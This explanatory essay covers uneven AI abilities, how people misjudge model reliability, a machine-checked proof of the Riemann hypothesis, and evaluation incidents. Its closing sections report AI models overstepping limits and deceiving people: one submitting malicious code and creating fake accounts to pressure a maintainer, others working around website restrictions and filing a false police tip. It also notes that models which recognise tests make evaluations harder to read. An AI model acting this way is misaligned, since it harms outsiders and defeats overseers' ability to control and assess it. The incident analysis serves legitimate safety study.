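Karpathy, the former ImageNet labeller, has a different reply. In a 2024 post quoted in The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together as they grow up. He is right about people, but models' scores are also correlated, in several of the factor analyses more strongly than people's usually are. The difference is in which abilities are correlated. In 2025, AI systems solved five of the six problems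 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, the engineer Anuradha Weeraman told leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk. A person who could solve the olympiad problems would have realised that he needed to drive the car there.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that people are similar enough to each other to share a common scale, and so are language models, but that the two scales are only loosely related and neither is the natural one. Lewis gives the example of a bat scientist, who would rate human eyesight as excellent and human sonar as very poor. People's abilities also look more even than they are, because the designers of intelligence tests deliberately avoid specialised knowledge.

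This seems right, and it means that "jagged" is a poor description of AI taken on its own. The word is still useful for thinking about trust, because people tend to guess what a model can do from what they know about other people. This is the same kind of mistake as assuming that a bat has excellent eyesight because it hunts easily in the dark.

### Tests chosen for their contrast

ARC-AGI and HellaSwag were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Models will look jagged on a collection with many such tests, but they might look uniformly superhuman on a collection of arithmetic problems and spelling tests.

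But the choice of tests can also make AI look more capable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, and that AI does much less well on the messy work inside AI companies. Lewis points out that adding many hard programming tests to an index tilts it towards models that are good at programming. Developers and buyers of AI are often interested in exactly those tasks, so there is no neutral collection of tests.

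If people do better on some tests and models do better on others, the two do not fit on a single scale, however unusual those tests are. But measuring how jagged a model is requires a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and there is no agreed sample. The evidence against a single scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of the jaggedness index.

### Whether jaggedness will fade

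Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged, but they consider the possibility that an advanced system could remove its own weaknesses by learning whatever it lacked. Some evidence supports this possibility. Gemini's puzzle score rose from below average to above average in one generation. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's main forecast is that, if recent trends continue, models will match domain experts on puzzles by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028.

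On the ten-part profiles, GPT-5 has more than twice GPT-4's total, but its scores are slightly more uneven, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 2.7 for GPT-4. The unevenness grew because the scores for reasoning and mathematics rose by six or seven points while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Since jaggedness fell between two Gemini models on two tests but rose here, it is hard to claim a general trend.

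*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives reasons to expect some weaknesses to last. It argues that AI improves fastest where there is plenty of training data and a good test. Abilities such as noticing one's own mistakes leave few traces in text, and the labs' published tests rarely measure them. In one example, leading models wrote competent code for a chess endgame practice app but often filled the app with impossible positions. They could have checked the positions with software already in the app.

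Mineault and colleagues also studied how success falls as tasks get longer. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the length of task that a model completes half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The length it completes 80 percent of the time stayed at about a fifth of that, so models did not become more like people, for whom the ratio is about one twenty-fifth. People's success drops early but then declines much more slowly. If both follow a Weibull curve, which is often used to model failures, then on tasks ten times as long as those each completes half the time, models would succeed about 3 percent of the time and people about 21 percent.

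*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) compares the problem to training robots in simulations. A robot that learns to walk in a simulation can sometimes walk in the real world straight away, but other skills transfer less well. Lee thinks similar gaps between practice and reality help explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics faster than law or architecture.

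These explanations fit METR's finding that judgement lags behind, since developers cannot easily train a model on something they cannot score. The gap may not be permanent, because better tests and data could help developers train abilities they have neglected, as probably happened with abstract puzzles.

The weaknesses that remain may be harder to notice. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people on important parts of many tasks. It adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. A developer can test whether a model misreads clocks far more easily than whether it can judge which research questions are worth asking.

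AI could also become stronger than most people at everything and still be jagged. Suppose a model were 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 0.5 above it in visual reasoning. It would be accurate to call the model stronger than the average person, but its jaggedness index would be 1.25, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. About three in ten people would still be better than the model at visual reasoning, which a user who judged it by its mathematics would not expect.

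## Office work with language models: trust when ability varies from task to task

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic office tasks with or without GPT-4, then the strongest AI model available. The working paper on the experiment, released that September, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues explain in the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), that tasks which look equally hard to a person may lie on different sides of this frontier. People do better work with AI than without it on tasks inside the frontier, but worse work on tasks outside it.

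Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence", which came a year later, describes the AI systems themselves, as does the jaggedness index. The frontier is about the people who use those systems, so it depends partly on what users expect from the systems.

Each consultant first did a warm-up task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had good reason to try, because the results of the top fifth would go to their supervisors.

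About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks to launch it, such as dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The rest had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, though a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the data and the interviews.

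| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

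The gains on the shoe tasks look solid, since experts in shoe design later regraded the work and gave the consultants with GPT-4 an even larger advantage. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), consultants who had scored below average in the warm-up improved by 43 percent, and the others by 17 percent. They still had access to GPT-4 when they did the work, so this doesn't show that they learned anything from it.

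On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered consultants' accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Yet graders who did not know the right answer gave consultants with GPT-4 higher marks for coherence, even when their recommendations were wrong. A manager reading a clear, well-argued report would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

The brand case is a single task that the researchers adjusted over several rounds until the AI could not do it reliably, so the result cannot show how often AI misleads consultants. But it shows that such tasks can look like ordinary consulting work, and that highly selected professionals can fail to recognise one.

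The prompting materials helped slightly on the shoe task and probably did harm on the brand case, although the difference there, 70.6 versus 60 percent, falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Consultants who received the materials also finished the brand case almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone. One plausible explanation is that the materials encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 more, which was a bad idea for this task.

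The consultants needed to trust GPT-4 with the press release and doubt it on the brands, so a moderate amount of trust in everything would have been wrong for both tasks. "Establish trust" describes this need poorly because the three-stage framing includes only one goal for a system at a given level.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, described two ways of coping with this variation in ability in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing. Centaurs divide the work, giving some tasks to the AI and keeping the rest. Cyborgs go back and forth with the AI within a single task. According to the 2025 review, both groups did better than consultants who used GPT-4 passively. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a style, so better consultants may have chosen better methods. Centaurs also have to know beforehand which tasks to hand over.

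### Newer models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used newer models and a wider range of work than the 2023 experiment, but did not replicate it. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, worked either without AI or with one of 13 models.

The benefits were again uneven. On analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, AI raised grades by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale and earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gains were 0.27 points and $0.34 a minute, and neither was clearly different from zero.

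Some of this unevenness came from the set-up, because the models could only exchange text with the workers. The AI agents of 2026 can operate a spreadsheet themselves, so the frontier has probably moved a long way on such tasks. Merali also didn't include a task chosen to mislead the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether professionals with newer models still make mistakes like those in the brand case.

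Each year of progress in the models reduced the time people took by about 8 percent. But the work people did with the models did not improve, even though what the models produced on their own kept getting better. Merali concludes that people stop once the work is good enough. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 out of 7 earned the same bonus as a 7. If the pattern also holds in ordinary offices, a company could buy a much stronger model and see little improvement in its reports.

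### How people guess what a model can do

A consultant who has just watched GPT-4 produce ten good ideas for a shoe has to guess whether it can also analyse a company's brands. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

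For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that a small language model trained on the responses could predict them fairly well. Its predictions suggest that people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of cases) than after a right one (32 percent).

These patterns would often make sense if the model were a person. Someone who can work out how much of each extra dollar a household spends can surely do simple arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, answered such a question correctly and then got a short sum wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who likewise found that people expect AI to have trouble with the same things people do.

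Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a better model less useful. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind.

Someone who sees the weaker model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. Someone who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it equally many questions in each, it will be right two thirds of the time. The stronger model is at least as good as the weaker one in every subject, but whether it is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose each right answer adds 1 and each wrong answer subtracts $c$. On one question from each subject, the first user gains 1 and the second gains $2 - c$,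 so the weaker model is more useful whenever $c$ is greater than 1.

To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is a person's estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits someone who will use a model that is right more than half the time, and 99 suits someone who insists on 99 percent. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

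GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) with $\alpha = 1$, but the worst (0.379) with $\alpha = 99$, which gives mistakes more weight. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

The ranking at $\alpha = 99$ is weak evidence for this, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low scores matter more. When wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the wrong answers. A score of 0.38 means that people gave those answers, on average, roughly a 62 percent chance of being right. These figures come from the small language model's predictions of people's responses, not from the responses themselves, but they suggest that people were about equally overconfident in every model's wrong answers.

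According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they have seen evidence to the contrary.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. The 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher.

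Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so success at grammar is some evidence of success elsewhere. The strength of that evidence matters, but the users had no way of knowing it.

The other main result was that, within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. These estimates strongly affected whether they accepted the AI's answers. A user who starts a new task with too much trust in the AI may therefore accept quite a few wrong answers before becoming more careful.

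### When people and AI do better together

In the brand case, people did the task better than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could average results from very different tasks.

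| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people using the AI 69 percent. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people using the AI 90 percent.

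The birds experiment and others like it show that people can gain a lot from an AI that is weaker than they are, if they know when to rely on it. The three-stage framing, however, reserves trust for AI that is as capable as people and treats weaker AI as a matter for its developers. Users of a weaker AI may need appropriate trust the most, since they have more wrong answers to reject.

Part of the pattern probably arises because a person made the final decision in most of these experiments. A person who is better than the AI can ignore its bad advice and lose nothing, but a person who is worse has to defer to it almost every time just to match it. The type of work mattered too. Combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, and relatively better on creating things such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the results involved creation.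 Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that their own experiment fits this pattern, since AI helped people invent a shoe but made them worse at choosing a brand.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well combinations of humans and AI did. This comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways, so it could miss a modest benefit.

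An experiment can also make explanations look more helpful than they are. Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time and an AI is right 90 percent of the time. Anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even a nonsensical explanation. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, knew of no experiment in which explanations had improved accuracy by more than this extra trust could account for.

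In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem by using an AI that was about as accurate as people, which is very close to the second stage of the framing. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations did not increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they increased trust but not appropriate trust. The later hospital study of biased models, in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians, is consistent with this.

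Lai and colleagues suggest that the effect of explanations depends on the kind of task. When an AI imitates a skill people already have, such as recognising an insulting comment, people can check its reasons against their own, though they find this easier for some mistakes than others. In one experiment on toxic comments, explanations led to fewer false alarms but more missed cases, probably because people can dismiss a harmless phrase the AI has highlighted but are less likely to notice a toxic phrase it hasn't highlighted.

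When an AI has instead found patterns that people don't know, people have little to check its reasons against. Lai and colleagues therefore propose tutorials that teach people the patterns first. If Lai and colleagues are right, machine teaching sometimes has to come before appropriate trust, which reverses the order in the three-stage framing.

Another approach is to control when the AI gives advice. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes a system by Noti and Chen that offers advice only when it is likely to help the user, which can lead to better decisions than advising constantly. Such a system needs an estimate of where the person and the AI each do well, but the user doesn't have to understand any individual answer.

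### Why one score misstates a model's value

Companies often choose an AI model by its score on a public benchmark, but their own work may be quite different from the benchmark. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5 percent of drafting tasks and 35 percent of analysis tasks, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its error rate on the benchmark is 20 percent. A company whose work is four fifths analysis will see an error rate of 29 percent, and one whose work is four fifths drafting will see 11 percent. If $u_i$ is task $i$'s share of the company's work, $b_i$ its share of the benchmark and $e_i$ the model's error rate on it, then

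$$\text{company's error rate} - \text{benchmark error rate} = \sum_i (u_i - b_i)\,e_i$$

In the theoretical paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans argues that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. Gans recommends that providers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can weight the results by their own workload.

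Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a further reason why averages can make a model look better than it is. He represents all possible tasks as a line, with known points where the model can answer correctly. Between these points the model has to interpolate, and its answers are less reliable when the gap is longer.

Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres. But a user whose tasks fall at random along the line lands in an 8-metre gap 80 percent of the time, so the average gap the user experiences is

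$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test that counted every gap once would make the model look better than it is for this user.

In Gans's model, the average error in a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$. Using the AI is worth $1 - \text{error}/q$, where $q$ is how much error the user can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. If $q$ is 1, using the AI helps on average in gaps shorter than 6 metres. The table compares a user who relies on the AI everywhere with one who knows the length of each gap and uses the AI only where it helps on average.

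| Gaps | Average gap the user experiences | Value of relying on AI everywhere | Value of avoiding bad gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 metres | 6.8 metres | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 1 and 4 metres | 3.4 metres | +0.43 | +0.43 |

When the gaps are longer, a user who can't tell the long ones from the short ones is better off without the AI, but it is still useful to someone who can. Doubling the number of pylons makes the AI safe to use everywhere, and knowing which gaps are long no longer helps. The user still spends 80 percent of the time in the longer gaps, so the AI is just as uneven as before, relative to its average. In the full version of Gans's model, the gaps vary at random and a few long ones always remain, so knowing which gaps are long keeps some value however good the AI becomes.

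In office work, information about reliability is most valuable when a model is useful for some tasks but not yet good enough to rely on for all of them. Whether it is good enough depends on the stakes and on what the user would do without it. Human ability matters only because it affects how good that alternative is. A careful expert and a hurried beginner could therefore need different information about the same model.

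The model is much simpler than real office work, where tasks do not lie along a line and people choose which ones to give to an AI instead of encountering them at random. Those choices could reduce their exposure to the long gaps, or increase it if people generalise as badly as the participants in Vafa and colleagues' calculus example. The inspection paradox also disappears if a benchmark samples tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them.

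Users can learn where the gaps are by trial and error, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. The gaps also change with each new model. In a New York Times article on jagged intelligence, which The Irish Times reprinted, Gans says that people don't always know where the gaps are, while another economist, Alex Imas, says that the gaps are closing. Both can be true, and a user who learned to avoid GPT-4 for brand analysis in 2023 might now be avoiding newer models for that task without good reason. A provider can rerun its tests for each category on the day it releases a new model, and so find the remaining gaps much faster than users would by trial and error.

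## AI mathematics and unintended actions in 2026

Computers can check mathematical proofs, whereas a provider that tests its model on office work needs someone to judge the quality of the reports. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, passed a computer check, although no person understood the whole argument.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss had found a way to estimate how many primes there are below a given number. For a million, his estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function, which for any $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

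$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would keep the errors small in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number.

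On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of joint work in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments. By its account, Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The proof also covers the version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used.

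Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step.

### How a proof checker works

Lean has two parts. A large one translates what a person or an AI has written, with all its shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A small one, the kernel, checks the result step by step.

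In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose we have a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and another that 12 is divisible by 4. Applying the first proof to the second gives a proof that 12 is even. Applying it to a proof that 15 is divisible by 5 gives an error, because the function accepts only proofs of divisibility by 4. Lean's kernel carries out checks of this kind, which don't depend on why anyone would take a particular step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

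Machine checking makes the length of a proof much less of a problem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and proved statements) in the exported proof. One program checked them in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. A person who spent a minute on each, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years.

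But the kernel can check only what someone has written in Lean. A week before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained on his blog, Xena, how to judge a claim that a computer has checked a proof. The post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), includes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the faulty version false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The opposite error would be worse, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

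*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four tests for Alpöge's code within about a day.

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the Lean statement the real hypothesis? | Yes, it is the existing definition in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, for dozens of people, who all obtained the same proof file |
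| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Yes, according to two independent comparison tools |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes, according to several checkers in different programming languages |

The first answer is reassuring because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the problem easier by choosing how to state it. The statement is a couple of lines long, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

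Many results lack this advantage. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks on Alpöge's proof and found no errors. Datta reports that by the end of the month, a team of mathematicians had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and said that it was correct. The original had 17 million lines, so most of them were unnecessary.

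### What the check covers

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel never inspected one part of the proof, and that the old nanoda accepted that part. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

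Using several checkers helps most when their faults are unrelated. If two such checkers each had a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million. The Collatz case is a reason to be cautious about that calculation, because someone who searches for a proof that fools both checkers can do much better than chance.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had stronger protection. Two of the checkers that accepted it, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported file that could not run any code hidden in the original. According to Xataka, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the log of checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was approximately zero.

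Human referees have been less certain about long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

This is a good case of appropriate trust, because the checkers accept a valid proof and reject a faulty one regardless of who wrote it. The trust did not require any explanation of how Claude works or depend on how Claude compares with human mathematicians.

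That trust covers only the formal proof, though, and people usually read something else. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

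In October, OpenAI released a large collection of papers, 290 of which include Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 of these in which the code does not even state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a student who works through one of those papers may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

### What mathematicians have learned so far

Earlier in the autumn, Claude agents produced Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems and using 29,500 of them. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, thought the new code revealed nothing about mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, must contain a great deal that mathematicians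 did not know, but they have yet to extract most of it.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. He hopes that understanding this one will lead to new areas of mathematics and new conjectures. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects an understood proof to complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Both are describing what they hope to learn, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it is not yet possible to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere, because the proof is so long, broad and rough.

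Alpöge has outlined one idea that other number theorists can follow. The proof descends from a method of Sergei Stepanov's for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which the task is to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov built a function of degree $d$ with a zero at every solution, repeated $m$ times. A function of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if there are $N$ solutions, then

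$$mN \le d, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

For example, if every solution is a zero of a function of degree 1,000, there are at most 1,000 solutions, or at most 50 if each zero repeats 20 times.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory. They used a chain of lifts, in which each lift replaces one more repeat. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain should be $\sqrt{X}$ lifts long. An expert can learn from this in a minute because it connects a new step to a familiar method. A list of 1.5 million checked declarations doesn't mark this step as more important than any other.

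Several people are trying to produce readable accounts of the proof. Rubinstein published an explanatory draft within two days of the announcement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge, who admits not yet understanding all the arguments, plans to simplify the proof and write it up properly. Saha thinks mathematicians working together could reduce it to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

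Alessandro Maria Masullo has released an incomplete 900-page draft of a proof written without AI. If its gaps can be filled, mathematicians might learn why the hypothesis is true from a person before they learn it from the AI's argument.

The checker can help with this work even though it doesn't explain the proofs it checks. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for a computer check of a proof he had small lingering doubts about. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. When people remove a step from a formal proof, they can see immediately whether the rest still holds, so they can safely shorten an argument while they are still learning it.

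### Teaching through conversation

The chess grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment had to learn from the program's moves alone, because AlphaZero could not answer questions. A mathematician can ask a language model why a step is there, ask for a simpler case, or say which part of an explanation made no sense.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose building on this in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, the model converses with a person, works out what that person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model better. Most interpretability research instead treats the model as an object to examine from outside. Kim and colleagues would judge the model as one might judge a teacher, by how much the person understands at the end.

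They acknowledge that conversation sacrifices completeness, and that it is a poor safeguard against a model that might be deceptive because it relies on the model's cooperation. They also acknowledge that it is hard to evaluate, because the student's replies shape the lesson, so researchers cannot test the method separately from the people who use it.

Mathematics should be one of the best subjects for such a teacher, because the student can ask for a Lean proof that one statement follows from another. This removes much of the danger that a fluent explanation is false. It would not help with remarks such as "this is the key idea" or "the rest is routine", which have no formal proof but are often what a student most needs.

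Alpöge's experience is a reason for caution. He has probably talked to Claude about this problem for longer than almost anyone, yet he still cannot explain parts of the proof and has warned that some of his own descriptions may need correcting. But those weeks of conversation were aimed at finding a proof, and a model asked to teach might have done better. The real test of such teaching would be whether people could use the ideas to prove something else. If they could only repeat the explanation, it would be hard to tell how much they had understood.

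### Why Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident*. The paper concerns a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that the institute ran in July. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

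The institute had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. Those settings made the attack possible, but the investigators still had to find out why the model carried it out.

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the project because it mistook it for part of an exercise, with no real person on the other side. They replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This information did not make attacks rarer, which suggests that a misunderstanding did not cause the original attack.

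When the investigators asked Mythos 5 about the attack outside the scenario, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. It could still attack within the scenario, so a lack of moral knowledge probably doesn't explain its behavior.

DeGrave and colleagues used the same basic approach on their COVID-19 networks, changing one thing in the input and running the network again. Swapping the letters on two X-rays changed the output enormously, which identified a cause. In the institute's replays, the change hardly affected the output, which is evidence against one explanation but doesn't establish another.

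Even that conclusion could be wrong. The model may not have treated what the investigators told it as true, since a made-up scenario could easily contain the same sentence. Its answer to a direct question about harm also doesn't show whether harm played any part in its processing during the attack. Finding that out would probably require examining the model's internal activity at the time.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the decline hard to interpret. Suppose an older model recognises the test in 20 percent of runs and a newer one in 80 percent, and both attack half the time when they do not recognise it and never when they do. The older model would then attack in 40 percent of all runs and the newer one in 10 percent, even though they would behave identically in any situation that did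 not look like a test. These numbers are invented, but the real results could have the same explanation.

Anthropic published its own report, *An Alignment Assessment of the UK AISI Cybertesting Incident*, the same month. It calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The phrase fairly describes creating fake accounts to pressure someone, but it doesn't explain why the model did it. It remains unclear why a model that could describe the attack as harmful went ahead with it.

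### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

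In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller and older model than Mythos 5, so the two incidents should not count as evidence about a single system, and they may have different causes. Together they suggest that unintended actions are not confined to the most capable models.

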